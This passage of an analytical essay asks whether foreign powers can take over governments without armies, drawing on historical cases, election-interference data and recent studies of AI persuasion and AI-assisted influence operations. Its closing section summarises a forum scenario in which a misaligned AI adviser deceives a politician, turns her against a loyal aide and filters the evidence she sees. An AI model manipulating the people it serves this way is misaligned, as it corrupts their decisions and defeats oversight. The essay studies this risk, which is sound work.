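| Could the target check? | Not in time | Mostly saw what the Germans chose to show | Not until 1960–61 |
| Time to decide | Days | Weeks | Years |
| Existing fear | Another war with Germany | Bombing of cities | Surprise nuclear attack |
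| Demand | Accept German troops on German soil | Stay out of a war over Czechoslovakia | Leave West Berlin |
| Outcome | France accepted | Britain and France stayed out | The Western powers stayed |

A bluff seems to need some real strength, so that the target has something true to extrapolate from. Ladislav Bittman, a former Czechoslovak disinformation officer whom Mihalka quotes, says that a deception has to start from plausible facts that the other side can verify. In 1963 the Czechoslovak general staff tried to mislead NATO by building fake missile ramps and pretending to move army units. Bittman says that the operation was very costly and that NATO's commanders did not react. AI-made evidence of force might reduce the expense.

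A weak bluff can work if the target has little time to decide. Göring's invented threat to bomb Prague only had to be believable until Hácha signed. Khrushchev's bluff about Soviet missiles had to last for years, which gave the Americans time to build spy satellites.

None of these bluffs made a government hand over control of its country. Germany's exaggeration of its air strength came closest, because it helped keep Britain and France from defending Czechoslovakia, but the German divisions on the Czechoslovak border were real. A bluff may therefore be better at keeping outsiders from defending a target than at making the target surrender.

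### Why a bluff lasts only until someone tests it

A government decides how to answer a threat using its own estimate of q, but the result of refusing depends on the actual q, which is zero for a pure bluff. A government that refuses a bluff loses nothing and learns that the threat was probably empty.

Suppose a government thinks there is an 80 percent chance that a threat is serious, and that a serious threatener attacks after half of all refusals. Its estimate of q is then 0.4. The estimate falls to 0.33 after one refusal that brings no attack, and to 0.25 after a second. With L at 0.36, a 10 percent chance of winning and war damage of 0.3, giving in makes sense only if q is above 0.3. The demand would therefore have worked at first, but it fails once two deadlines have passed without an attack.

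The first governments to refuse may well be those with more at stake, which would have refused at 0.4 too. The Western powers were in roughly this position in Berlin. Khrushchev demanded so much that he invited a test of his threats, which would make later ones less believable. Hitler's demand in 1936 was small enough that nobody tested him.

Satellite photographs let the Americans test Soviet missile claims much more safely than by refusing a demand, since looking at a launch site does not risk a war. But photographs can expose a bluff only by showing that missiles are missing, so they are less useful against a state that has the forces but does not intend to use them, as with the Soviet divisions around Poland in 1981.

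The exposure of his bluff hurt Khrushchev. In his speech, Gilpatric said that the United States had sped up deliveries of missile submarines and expanded production capacity for its new Minuteman missile. Mihalka counts the American buildup among the results of the bluff, though it was not the only cause, since the Kennedy administration kept building after it knew the missile gap was false. Soviet leaders also lowered their claims. In January 1962 the defense minister, Rodion Malinovsky, agreed that the two sides were equal, and in May Khrushchev felt the need to insist that Soviet strength was "not illusory".

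In 1962 Khrushchev tried to make up for his shortage of ICBMs by secretly sending shorter-range missiles to Cuba. A historian told HistoryNet that Khrushchev planned to reveal them in November, once they were ready, and then negotiate. An American U-2 photographed them in October, and he had to withdraw them.

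## What the cases have in common and where they differ

The table compares attempts between 1939 and 1981 to take over a government from outside or to restore control over one. A rival force is any army that could fight the takeover, whether the target's own or another power's.

| Case | Local partners | Foreign troops behind them | Believable threat | Rival force | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
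| Czech lands, 1939 | Hardly any | At the border, then inside | Yes | None in a position to fight | Taken over |
| Finland, 1939–40 | Exiles in Moscow | Yes, but held off | Only after the invasion | Finnish army | Failed |
| Denmark, 1940 | Danish Nazis, not used | Yes | Yes | Soon stood down | Gave in; kept its government until 1943 |
| Norway, 1940 | Quisling's small party | Yes | Yes | Norwegian and Allied troops | Quisling fell in six days |
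| Baltic states, 1940 | Small parties | Yes | Yes | None in a position to fight | Taken over |
| Greece, Dec. 1944 | Communists with their own army | No | No | British troops | Failed |
| Poland, Romania, Bulgaria, Hungary, East Germany, 1944–49 | Communist parties | Yes | Yes | None able to win | Taken over |
| France, 1944–47 | Largest party in 1946 | No | No | Western troops, French army | Did not try |
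| Italy, 1944–48 | Party of 2 million | No | No | Western troops, then Italian army | Lost the election |
| Finland, 1944–48 | Almost a quarter of the vote | Nearby | Yes | Finnish army | Not taken over |
| Austria, 1945–55 | About 5 percent of the vote | In the east | Partly | Western armies | Not taken over |
| Iranian Azerbaijan, 1945 | Pishevari's party | Yes | Yes | Iranian army, blocked | Took the province |
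| Iranian Azerbaijan, 1946 | Pishevari's party | No | Fading | Iranian army | Fell |
| Czechoslovakia, Feb. 1948 | 38 percent of the vote | In neighboring countries | Disputed | Army stayed out | Taken over |
| Hungary, 1956 | Kádár | Yes | Yes | Armed rebels | Control restored |
| Czechoslovakia, 1968 | Indra and Biľak | Yes | Yes | Army stayed in barracks | Control restored in eight months |
| Poland, 1981 | Jaruzelski | Mostly nearby | Yes | None | Polish troops restored control |

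In the last three rows, Moscow was keeping control rather than gaining it. Denmark kept its government, and the French party did not try to seize power. Excluding these five rows leaves 18 attempts, counting Finland and Azerbaijan twice and every other country once. Fourteen had a foreign army behind them, and 10 of those succeeded. Three had no such army, and all failed. Prague in 1948 could go in either group.

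The strong claim therefore holds unless Prague is an exception. The weak claim looks good too, but the sample is small. Without Prague, there were 17 attempts, and ten succeeded. If armies made no difference and the successes fell at random, all three attempts without an army would still have failed about one time in twenty. If Prague counts as a success without an army, a gap at least as large as the one observed would occur by chance about one time in seven. Even these odds overstate the evidence for the weak claim, because they count the three Baltic states separately although Stalin took them in a single operation. Counting them as one case, and the five East European countries as another, raises the one in twenty to about one in five.

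The size of the local party predicts very little. Finland's communists were stronger than Hungary's, and the Baltic parties were tiny. The rival force column fits the outcomes best. Takeovers succeeded in exactly the cases where nobody was in a position to fight them and win. But it is easier to judge who was in that position after learning who won, so part of this fit may be hindsight.

### Hammond's twenty-two takeovers

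Thomas Hammond's list of successful communist takeovers since 1917, in *The Anatomy of Communist Takeovers*, gives a larger sample. The 22 cases sort roughly like this:

| Route to power | Cases | Number |
|---|---|---|
| Soviet troops | Outer Mongolia, Tannu Tuva, Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania, Poland, Bulgaria, Romania, Hungary, East Germany, North Korea | 11 |
| Chinese troops | Tibet | 1 |
| Home-grown army | Russia, Yugoslavia, Albania, China, North Vietnam, Cuba | 6 |
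| Election to limited power | San Marino, Kerala, West Bengal | 3 |
| Disputed | Czechoslovakia | 1 |

A foreign army brought the communists to power in 12 of the 22 cases (55 percent), and a home-grown army did so in another six, for a total of 18 (82 percent). But a party that wins a civil war with its own soldiers, or an election without outside help, is not an example of foreign subversion. Excluding these cases leaves 13, all of which involved a foreign army except Czechoslovakia.

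Some of the cases could be classified differently, depending on how much weight is given to a foreign army's role. In Bulgaria, local conspirators seized the capital as the Red Army arrived. The Red Army helped Tito take Belgrade, and the Soviet occupation of Manchuria gave Mao's forces a base and captured Japanese weapons. Albania is easier to classify because its ruling party was a product of war against foreign occupiers (Mëhilli, 2021, *1945 and Communist Albania in an International Perspective*). Depending on these choices, about 11 to 14 of the takeovers owed a lot to a foreign army.

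The three elected governments had very little to take over. Kerala and West Bengal are states of India, and their communist ministers never controlled the Indian army. India's central government dismissed Kerala's communist government in 1959. San Marino is a tiny republic surrounded by Italy.

Hammond concludes from his cases, first, that communists need armed force and, second, that every takeover except Cuba's happened close to an existing communist state. In *Vallankumoukset ja politologia* ("Revolutions and Political Science"), a hostile review of Hammond's book, Susiluoto objects that Hammond never asks where the communists got their armed force, and argues that the Bolsheviks would hardly have lasted a week without at least the indirect support of the peasants. This is a good point about the six home-grown armies, which had to recruit people before they could use force, but it applies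 much less to the other 12 cases, where the soldiers came from abroad.

Testing the weak claim also requires looking at failures as well as successes. Some failed attempts had an army behind them, as in Poland in 1920, when the Red Army brought a Polish communist government with it and lost outside Warsaw. Others, such as the communist risings in Germany between 1918 and 1923, had no army.

### The target's own army

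In three hard cases, the decisive soldiers belonged to the country whose government fell.

In Prague in February 1948, the defense minister, General Ludvík Svoboda, kept the army out of the dispute, which left the communists' police and armed workers in control of the streets. They did not need a Soviet garrison to achieve this, though fear of a Soviet invasion may also have influenced President Beneš.

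In August 1953, the CIA and British intelligence helped overthrow Iran's prime minister, Mohammad Mosaddegh. Their first attempt failed when officers loyal to him arrested the colonel who had brought the shah's order dismissing him. Three days later, Iranian soldiers with tanks joined crowds in Tehran and attacked Mosaddegh's house.

In June 1954 a few hundred exiles backed by the CIA invaded Guatemala and made little progress. President Jacobo Árbenz fell because his own officers would not fight the exiles and told him to resign. The officers acted partly out of fear that the United States would invade if they defeated the exiles.

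Guatemala therefore fits the strong claim, because people believed the threat behind the exiles. Iran fits it less well, because Mosaddegh had little reason in 1953 to expect a foreign invasion. Iran refutes the strong claim if coercive backing has to come from a foreign army. If the target's own army counts, the claim survives but becomes much less interesting, because it then means only that governments fall when the soldiers in the capital turn against them or stop protecting them.

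Perhaps a takeover has to control or neutralize whoever could stop it by force. A foreign army is the most reliable way to do this because it does not depend on finding officers who will cooperate. Quisling, for example, ordered an officer to arrest the Norwegian government, and the officer refused.

### American covert operations

In *Covert Regime Change* (2018), O'Rourke used declassified files to identify 64 covert and 6 open American attempts to replace foreign governments between 1947 and 1989. An American-backed government took power in 25 of the covert cases, or 39 percent. Four of the open interventions succeeded, in Lebanon, the Dominican Republic, Grenada and Panama, and two failed, in North Korea and Libya. The four successes were all in small countries, so they are weak evidence that open force works better in general.

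Success depended heavily on who protected the target:

| Target's Cold War alignment | Covert attempts that succeeded |
|---|---|
| Soviet ally | 10.3% |
| Non-aligned | 42.9% |
| American ally | 69.6% |

O'Rourke's explanation for the first figure is that operations against Soviet allies ran into Soviet military and security forces, which limited how much help Washington could give without risking war. The Americans failed in Eastern Europe for much the same reason that Stalin's parties failed in Western Europe. In *Roundtable 13-3* (Rovner, Grauer and colleagues, 2021), a discussion of O'Rourke's book, Grauer points out that the first eighteen covert operations against the Soviet Union and its allies all failed, and asks why a rational government would have kept trying.

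The 25 successes without an open invasion are weaker evidence against the strong claim than they first appear. Many were elections in countries such as Italy, France and Japan, where the party that Washington supported was already ahead, and O'Rourke doubts that American help decided them. Others were coups, which she says require a willing collaborator inside the country. Arming dissidents, the method that comes closest to building a new force from outside, had the worst record.

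Panama is a useful comparison because the target stayed the same. Covert attempts to remove its government failed from 1987 to 1989, and an American invasion succeeded in December 1989.

About half of the leaders installed by covert operations later lost power through assassination, revolution or another coup. A takeover should count as a success only if the new government stays in power, and by that standard the 39 percent success rate is much too high.

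### Interference in elections

Elections are the best place to look for influence without an army. In *When the Great Power Gets a Vote*, Levin collected data on 938 competitive national elections in 148 countries between 1946 and 2000. The United States or the Soviet Union (later Russia) intervened 117 times, in about one election in nine. Levin tested whether intervening for or against the governing party changed its share of the vote, after accounting for its previous result, economic growth and other factors. About 700 elections had enough data for this test.

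On average an intervention gave the side it helped about 3 percentage points. Public interventions, such as promises of aid or threats to withdraw it, added roughly 3 points more than secret ones. Levin thinks this is because a great power can offer voters far more than any local politician can, while a secret operation has to stay small to avoid exposure. *Introducing PEIG 2.0* (Levin, 2025) extends the data to 2014, with 37 percent more interventions, and finds no change in their effect after the Cold War.

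Levin argues that likely winners tend to refuse a great power's help because it loses them votes later and leaves them owing favors. In Venezuela in 1958, a presidential candidate facing a Soviet-backed opponent turned down help from the United States because he was confident of winning. If so, the estimated effect is less likely to come from great powers backing candidates who would have won anyway. When Levin repeated the analysis on 139 elections chosen to be more comparable, the estimated effect was slightly larger, at 3.5 points.

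Togliatti blamed his defeat in April 1948 on "brutal foreign intervention". Levin estimates that public interventions shift the vote by about 5 points on average. Moving 5 points from De Gasperi's Christian Democrats to the Popular Front would have changed the result from 48.5–31 to about 43–36, so the Christian Democrats would still have come first, though probably without an absolute majority. The effect in Italy may have been larger than average, since the American campaign was unusually big.

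A few points can decide a close election. Vojislav Kostunica won Yugoslavia's 2000 presidential election outright in the first round with 51.7 percent of the vote. In *Does foreign meddling in elections matter?*, Levin estimates that without American promises to lift sanctions he would have won about 46.5 percent, too little to win outright. But President Slobodan Milošević did not accept the result until huge crowds filled Belgrade and the police and army refused to defend him, so even a clear win at the polls depended on soldiers not fighting for the loser.

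Levin's results support the idea that a foreign power can, without an army, influence who governs another country. They do not show that it can take control of the state, because the winner of an election takes office under the existing constitution and has to face the voters again.

### Speed, intensity and control

Maschmeyer's *The Subversive Trilemma* explains why subversion often disappoints. Subversion works by secretly exploiting weaknesses in someone else's institutions or computers. Finding those weaknesses without being noticed takes time, and the systems that could do the most damage are usually the best protected. The subverter also never fully controls someone else's system, which may react in unexpected ways. Speed, intensity and control therefore work against one another, so a faster operation tends to have weaker effects and be harder to control.

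Maschmeyer tested this on five disruptive cyber operations against Ukraine. *Why Cyber War Is Subversive, and How that Limits its Strategic Value* (Maschmeyer, 2021) gives examples. Hackers prepared an attack on Ukraine's 2014 election in two months and overlooked the backups. Stuxnet, which physically damaged nuclear centrifuges, took at least five years to develop. NotPetya, a self-spreading program aimed at Ukraine in 2017, disrupted businesses in 65 countries, including Russia, which was behind it.

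Evidence about computer networks may not carry over to political parties, but the theory starts from older kinds of subversion and helps explain what an army adds. A government that discovers a plot can normally arrest the plotters, but the Soviet roadblock at Qazvin kept Tehran from doing so. Subversion backed by an army does not depend on secrecy, so it can be fast, as in the Baltic states, or take several years, as in Hungary. An army does not entirely solve the control problem, as Moscow found in Prague in 1968.

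Kastner and Wohlforth's *A Measure Short of War* covers a much longer period, from ancient Greece to the present. In an interview with Harvard's graduate school, Kastner gives the example of Philip II of Spain, who backed plots to overthrow or kill Elizabeth I of England and, when the plots failed, sent the Armada in 1588. Kastner also says history is full of people taking bribes to open a city's gates to an invading army. The bribe makes the conquest much easier, but it would not work without the army outside.

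This is a narrative history of selected episodes, so it cannot provide a success rate. It is useful here mainly because it includes many states other than Stalin's.

### Why the pattern could mislead

The cases are not a random sample of possible takeovers, because the attempts that Stalin discouraged are missing. This could bias the comparison in either direction. The parties that held back might have done better if only reckless ones went ahead, as in Athens, but would have done even worse if only those with unusually good prospects did.

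Historians may also have missed quiet successes. O'Rourke found 45 more covert attempts than the largest earlier academic study. Suppose foreign powers tried 20 takeovers without an army and 5 worked. If historians found all 15 failures but only one success, the recorded success rate would be 6 percent instead of 25. But when a party loyal to a foreign power takes control of a state's police, army and elections, the change is hard to overlook for long. Missing cases probably matter more for smaller kinds of influence, such as a minister on a foreign payroll.

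Most of the takeovers in the table also happened in the same decade and had the same patron. Stalin's caution, his distrust of independent communists and the condition of postwar Europe affected nearly all of them. O'Rourke's data help because they concern a different great power, but they too cover only the Cold War.

The hardest problem is separating the effect of troops from the effect of wanting to take over. Stalin cared more about Poland than about Austria, so he might have tried harder in Poland with any means he had. If so, some of the army's apparent effect was due to his interest. The best check is to look at places Soviet troops entered for other reasons, such as Bornholm and northern Norway, where troops without a strong motive to take over were not enough. The Winter War suggests that a strong motive was also not enough without an army that could win quickly.

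Korea comes closest to an experiment. In August 1945 two American officers hurriedly chose the 38th parallel as the line between the Soviet and American occupation zones. They did not base the line on where communists had support, and the Korean Communist Party had its headquarters in Seoul, in the American zone. By 1948 there was a communist state in the north and an anti-communist one in the south. Both occupiers also brought money, advisers and favored leaders, so even this case does not isolate the effect of their soldiers.

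## How persuasive AI has been shown to be

The parties and governments in these cases relied on human persuaders, such as organizers, editors and radio announcers. AI systems have now done better than some very good human persuaders in researchers' tests, but the tests were text chats with volunteers, mostly paid survey participants, who had little at stake.

### Against debaters and canvassers

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) is the most demanding test so far. It covers four experiments, with 18,978 conversations and 6,923 people to persuade. Several of the researchers work at the UK AI Security Institute, a government research body. The team registered its plans before collecting data, which makes it harder to pick out flattering results afterward.

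In the first three experiments, participants rated their agreement with a position on British policy from 0 to 100. They then exchanged text messages for about 14 minutes with a person or an AI system that argued for the position. Nobody told them which it was. Afterwards, they rated their agreement again. A control group chatted with an AI system about a non-political topic.

The human persuaders included 56 competitive debaters, four of them world champions. The debaters chose the issues, did about eight hours of paid research and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. The 19 canvassers came from a fundraising firm and had typically held about 10,000 conversations each.

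| Human persuaders | Their effect, in points | AI's lead over them, in points |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary people recruited online | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Best performers in a persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |

AI moved people by about 13 points on average. Of the participants who initially opposed the position, 48 percent supported it after talking to AI, compared with 24 to 34 percent for the groups of human persuaders. In the first two experiments, no individual human persuader had an estimated effect larger than AI's average.

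In the fourth experiment, participants could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children, a charity for which the canvassers' firm had raised money for seven years. The canvassers increased the average donation by 6.6 pence compared with the control group, and AI increased it by 21.3 pence, more than three times as much.

Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026) found in *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* that AI could get people to sign real petitions. But they found no correlation between AI's effects on people's opinions and its effects on their actions, so a large shift in opinion is a poor predictor of whether people will act on it.

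The four experiments tested persuasion by Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1 and 4.6, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, xAI's Grok 4.20, and OpenAI's GPT-5.4 and ChatGPT-4o. Stronger models have come out since.

### More words, faster

Forty-three of the debaters came back for coaching. They could practice against the AI that had beaten them, read its instructions and see what it would have written at any point in their old conversations. After the coaching, AI's lead fell from 6.0 points to 4.1, with each figure comparing the debaters only with AI conversations from the same experiment. But the debaters' own improvement was about one point, which could have been due to chance.

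The debaters had taken a minute and a half to write a message of about 54 words, whereas the AI wrote 294 words almost instantly. When the researchers then held the AI to roughly the debaters' length and speed, its lead over the coached debaters disappeared. The difference was 0.0 points, with a margin of error of about 1.7 either way.

So AI's advantage in these chats seems to come from how much it can write in the time available, not from a psychological technique that the debaters lacked. Hackenburg and colleagues think the extra information is what persuades people. The limits cut the number of checkable factual claims from about 37 per conversation to 12. Participants then rated the AI's arguments as weaker and said they had learned less, while their sense of being understood fell only about half as much. Across 13 groups of human and AI persuaders, the number of claims explained 89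 percent of the variation in how persuasive the groups were, while the number of accurate claims explained 75 percent. Participants could barely tell when their partner was making things up.

The result on length and speed is solid because the researchers varied both directly. It is less certain that facts explain the result, since a shorter message also has less room for everything else. Chen, Kalla and Le (2026), in *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models*, found that telling a model to rely on information made Claude and Grok more persuasive but GPT less persuasive. In the study's conversations, citing sources and numbers had almost no association with how much people changed their views.

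If volume is the main advantage, newer models may not gain much by writing even more, because people can read only so fast.

### Issues, candidates and advertisements

Two large studies appeared in December 2025, one in *Science* and one in *Nature*. The *Science* study, *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025), tested 19 models on 76,977 people and 707 political issues. Training a model specifically to persuade increased its persuasiveness by as much as 51 percent, and better instructions increased it by as much as 27 percent. Tailoring messages to the individual had a smaller effect. The methods that made AI more persuasive also made it less accurate.

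*AI chatbots can persuade voters* (Vargiu and Nai, 2025), a commentary on two studies, reports that the most persuasive combination of methods shifted people's views by 16 points on average, and by 26 points among those who had disagreed at the start. Ten times as much computing power added only about 1.6 points. The stronger models released since may therefore be only a little more persuasive unless someone trains them to persuade.

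Chatbots shifted opinion much less in a polarized presidential race than on a state ballot measure. In *Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues*, a 2025 *Nature* study by Lin, Czarnek and colleagues, chatbots argued for Kamala Harris or Donald Trump before the 2024 US election. Support for the chatbot's candidate rose by about 2 to 3 points on a 100-point scale. Likely Trump voters moved 3.9 points toward Harris, roughly four times the average effect of political advertisements tested in 2016 and 2020, according to *AI chatbots are reshaping political persuasion*, an article from the American think tank AEI. On a Massachusetts ballot measure to legalize psychedelic drugs, the effect was more than 10 points.

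Most Americans had presumably already made up their minds about Trump, and few had thought much about psychedelics. But in the 2025 national elections in Canada and Poland, the chatbots changed the share of people who said they would vote for a candidate by about 6 to 10 points, compared with 2 to 3 in the United States. When Lin and colleagues told some chatbots in Canada not to use facts, the gain for the Conservative candidate, Pierre Poilievre, was 2.5 points instead of 7.2. This supports the idea that information persuades, although Chen and colleagues object that forbidding facts may simply make a chatbot worse at arguing.

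Chen and colleagues compared AI with real campaign advertisements. They tested seven models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and xAI on 19,145 people and found Claude the most persuasive and Grok the least. In their first experiment, a chat with an AI raised support for letting illegal immigrants pay in-state college tuition by 20 percentage points, and an advertisement raised it by 13.5. On the minimum wage, the figures were 13.6 points for AI and about 6 for an advertisement from an earlier study.

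The comparison somewhat favors AI, because the advertisements lasted a minute at most, while the chatbot wrote more than 600 words in a typical chat. A single advertisement moved people by 13.5 points in the survey, but Vargiu and Nai estimate that political advertising changes how people actually vote by less than one point. Changing a vote is harder than changing an opinion about tuition, but the survey probably exaggerates what AI would do in a real campaign too.

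### How long the effects last

| What researchers measured | Right after the chat | Later |
|---|---|---|
| Support for a US presidential candidate | 2 to 3 points | About a third of the effect left after a month |
| Agreement with British policies, after talking to AI | 12.9 points | 1.9 points after 5 to 10 months |
| The same, after talking to a human | 7.3 points | 0.4 points, which could be chance |
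| Donations to Save the Children | AI 14.7 pence ahead of canvassers | No detectable effect after 4.5 months |

The one-third figure is less reliable than it looks. It is based on how well each person's immediate change predicted their later view. When Lin and colleagues compared the groups directly a month later, about a quarter of the effect on candidate preference remained, and they could not distinguish that remainder from zero.

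Hackenburg and colleagues asked participants in the British experiments to rate the same policies again in September 2026, and only about 14 percent of the AI's effect remained. Some people really had changed their minds, since they would be unlikely to keep up an answer for months to please a researcher. A vote or a signature takes only a moment, so even a short-lived effect could matter if it came at the right time.

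### When nobody has to talk politics

All these experiments began with a conversation about the issue. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, instead tested persuasion during ordinary chatbot use. They built a general-purpose chatbot based on DeepSeek V3.2 and Claude Sonnet 5, and gave 3,160 people four weeks to get used to it. For the next eight weeks, it subtly argued against some users' views on a universal basic income, a regular payment to everyone, whenever the subject could come up naturally. Other users had an ordinary chatbot, and some of them had one openly persuasive conversation at the end.

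Eight weeks of quiet persuasion moved opinion by 0.034 standard deviations (a measure of how widely people's views differ), while the single open conversation moved it by 0.36. Measured as support for a payment of $1,500 a month, the shifts were 1 and 21 percentage points, and the 1-point shift could have been chance. The effect of the quiet persuasion did not clearly grow over the eight weeks.

This is partly because the subject rarely came up. The chatbot mentioned basic income in about 3.4 percent of conversations, and 40 percent of the users it was meant to persuade never saw it mentioned, even after the researchers added features to encourage economic topics. But even users who did see the argument shifted their views by only about 0.07 standard deviations. A passing remark is evidently much less persuasive than a real argument. Users also rated this chatbot as slightly more biased and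 were less willing to keep using it.

A determined company could do more than this, since the researchers told the chatbot to be discreet and did not retrain the model. Still, reach seems to be a serious limit. In late September 2026, only about 0.5 percent of American conversations with Claude were about elections or voting, according to Anthropic figures cited by Velez and colleagues. If one voter in ten had a chat like those in the *Nature* study and it moved their votes by 2 points, the overall result would change by 0.2 points. That is far less than the roughly 3 points Levin found for great-power interference in elections before AI.

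### What states have used AI for

Most of the evidence from real influence operations comes from AI companies' reports on accounts they have banned. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025) counts more than 40 networks of all kinds since February 2024 and describes operators adding AI to work they already did.

In the most detailed case, described in OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026), a user linked to Chinese law enforcement asked ChatGPT to plan a covert campaign against the Japanese prime minister. ChatGPT refused, but the user later had it edit status reports, which suggested that the campaign had gone ahead without it. The wider effort seems to have used at least hundreds of staff and thousands of fake accounts. Its methods included posting in bulk, forging documents and impersonating American officials to frighten critics, which is closer to bluffing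 than to persuasion.

Other operators used AI mostly to write and translate. Accounts linked to Rybar, a Russian network, used it to produce posts and batches of short comments, which then appeared under names that seemed to come from different parts of the world. OpenAI's *June 2026 Threat Report* (2026) described a Chinese network that had generated posts against building data centers in the United States. In August OpenAI banned Russian accounts promoting a supposed expert community based in Israel (*Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia*, 2026).

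The measured effects are small and show only how much attention the posts got. Some of the AI-written posts that OpenAI studied got tens of thousands of views, while others from the same batch got almost none. OpenAI concluded that the account's popularity mattered more than the use of AI. It put another China-linked operation in the lowest category of the Breakout Scale, which ranks operations mainly by how far their content spreads, because the posts had stayed on one platform (OpenAI).

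View counts don't measure persuasion, so we cannot tell from these reports whether the operations changed anyone's mind. The companies also see only how their own models are used, and the Chinese operators used locally run models as well. The most effective operations may have gone undetected.

### How far this is from a takeover

People in the experiments had agreed to talk, and in the *Nature* study they knew the chatbot would try to persuade them, as Nature Asia (2025) points out. They risked nothing by changing their answer. Usually nobody in the chat argued the other side, whereas in a real crisis a government, an opposition and several foreign powers would all be arguing at once, probably with their own AI systems.

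They also had little reason to distrust the chatbot. DiGiuseppe and Robison (2026), in *Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities*, found that ChatGPT persuaded people less when they thought it was politically biased. A minister who knew that a message came from a hostile government would presumably be even harder to persuade.

Most importantly, no researcher asked anyone to surrender a government or disobey an order. In the contest with the canvassers, participants could give up at most one pound. The officer near Elverum whom Quisling told to arrest the Norwegian cabinet had much more to lose, and a takeover depends on how people like him respond.

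## Could AI persuasion replace military force, or only make it cheaper to use?

Under the yielding condition, L < q(1 − w + C), AI persuasion replaces an army only if it pushes L, the government's perceived loss from giving in, below zero. The government then hands over power even when q, its estimate of the chance of an attack, is zero. If AI only makes force easier to use, there still has to be a threat, but a smaller or less believable one is enough.

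In the starting example, a government puts L at 0.6 and expects to lose 1.2 on average in a war. The table shows how far persuasion would have to reduce L.

| Perceived chance of attack (q) | Giving in looks better if L is below | Persuasion must lower L by at least |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.60 |
| 0.1 | 0.12 | 0.48 |
| 0.25 | 0.30 | 0.30 |
| 0.4 | 0.48 | 0.12 |
| 0.5 | 0.60 | 0 |

Even a one-in-four chance of invasion halves the work.

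### Making surrender look mild and an attack look likely

A foreign power could use chatbots to describe a takeover as a coalition or a treaty of friendship, much as local partners did. It may gain more from learning what each official wants and fears. The Online Citizen's *Leaked documents expose China's AI-powered surveillance and influence network targeting Taiwan* (2026) reports that documents leaked from GoLaxy, a company spun off from a Chinese state research institute, include 170 profile files on Taiwanese politicians. Axios' *Foreign disinformation enters AI-powered era* (2025) also reports profiles of at least 117 members of the US Congress, but Axios could not verify the documents, and GoLaxy denies the claims. In Vanderbilt University's *AI propaganda has arrived* (2025), the political scientist Brett Benson says people used to think cost, scale and human labor limited propaganda,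 but "those limits no longer apply".

Such files could help a strong state avoid underestimating L, the mistake Sechser describes. They do not solve the assurance problem, because a minister who distrusts a powerful neighbor's promises has no reason to trust them more when a chatbot repeats them.

Fake evidence of force, which would raise q, is now very easy to make. In December 2025 a 17-year-old posted a fake television report of a military coup in Paris. He had learned the techniques online, according to News Central TV's *Burkinabe Teen Has No Regrets Over Fake Coup Video*. The video got more than 12 million views, according to Euronews' *Paris taken by a coup* (2025). An African head of state wrote to President Emmanuel Macron that he was "very worried", heise online's *Fake news about coup* reports.

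He checked the story by asking the man the army had supposedly overthrown. A government that fears an invasion can also phone its border posts or ask an ally for satellite images. Fakes would therefore work best in the last hours of an ultimatum, such as Göring's threat to bomb Prague, when there is little time to check.

A fabricated threat can also make the target arm itself, as Czechoslovakia did in May 1938 in response to unconfirmed reports of German divisions. And people who expect fakes may dismiss a real threat. After riots in France in October 2026, Macron accused foreign leaders of spreading AI-generated images of the riots, but did not identify the images. *Macron’s AI-fake claims and the crisis of video evidence* (Popular AI, 2026) argues that such accusations can make viewers doubt genuine recordings. Such doubt would hurt a state that has a real army and wants the other side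 to notice it.

### Dividing the army and choosing the government

In *Irregular Warfare, Part Two*, an essay for the US National Defense University, Garcia and Giordano (2026) expect AI-made campaigns to target soldiers' morale and their confidence in their leaders. They write that such campaigns often aim more to convince people that nobody can be trusted than to make them believe a particular lie. They give no measurements of how well this works. They think AI has greatly extended the reach of irregular warfare without changing its logic, which is close to the view that AI persuasion only makes force cheaper to use.

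The yielding condition supports the same conclusion. It multiplies w, the chance of winning, by q, so low morale in the army makes a government give in only if the government expects to need the army. The exception is an army that turns on its own government.

AI could also change who makes the decision. Its effect on elections would probably be limited, since foreign interference moved the vote by only a few points in Levin's data. Influencing the people already in office seems more likely to work.

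### The case for substitution

A foreign power may need to persuade only a handful of people. In Prague in 1948, the defense minister kept the army out of the dispute. In Norway in 1940, one officer might have ended the legitimate government by obeying Quisling. An AI system could spend years trying to persuade a few people like these.

*Powerful misaligned AIs may be extremely persuasive, especially absent mitigations*, a post on an AI safety forum, describes a scenario in which this happens inside a government. (A misaligned AI pursues goals its developers did not intend.) A politician's AI adviser tries to convince her that a longtime human adviser is secretly undermining her. She trusts the AI because it has usually been right, and because her state had to spend $40 million on emergency repairs after she dismissed its concerns about an infrastructure bill. Over a month, she also hears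 a remark from her chief of staff, reads a think tank report and gets a flood of emails from voters. Most of this traces back to the same AI. When she asks for evidence on the other side, it gives her the weakest arguments it can find.

The post answers three objections. The first is that governments might adopt AI slowly, but in January 2026 the US defense secretary promised to put leading AI models on every network in his department "very soon". The second is that officials might be stubborn, but those who distrust a very capable adviser will move more slowly than rivals who trust it. The third is that other people might expose the lie, but people have often kept false beliefs after others corrected them, and here the AI may also control which corrections people see.

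If this is right, it undermines an assumption behind the yielding condition, because a government can only weigh losses that it notices. Hitler needed a threat to get Seyss-Inquart into the Austrian interior ministry because Schuschnigg understood what the appointment meant. A trusted AI adviser could recommend someone like Seyss-Inquart as the best candidate. The chancellor would then perceive a gain (a negative L) and make the appointment even with q at zero. A foreign power could use salami tactics this way without an army, at least until somebody noticed the pattern.

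None of this requires the AI to make people believe absurd things. According to the post, the AI could probably get most people to do something "slightly crazy", such as dropping a loyal adviser, but probably couldn't convince them that 1 + 1 = 3. The eight-week test of stealth persuasion found almost no effect, but it didn't test people who depended on the chatbot to run a government.

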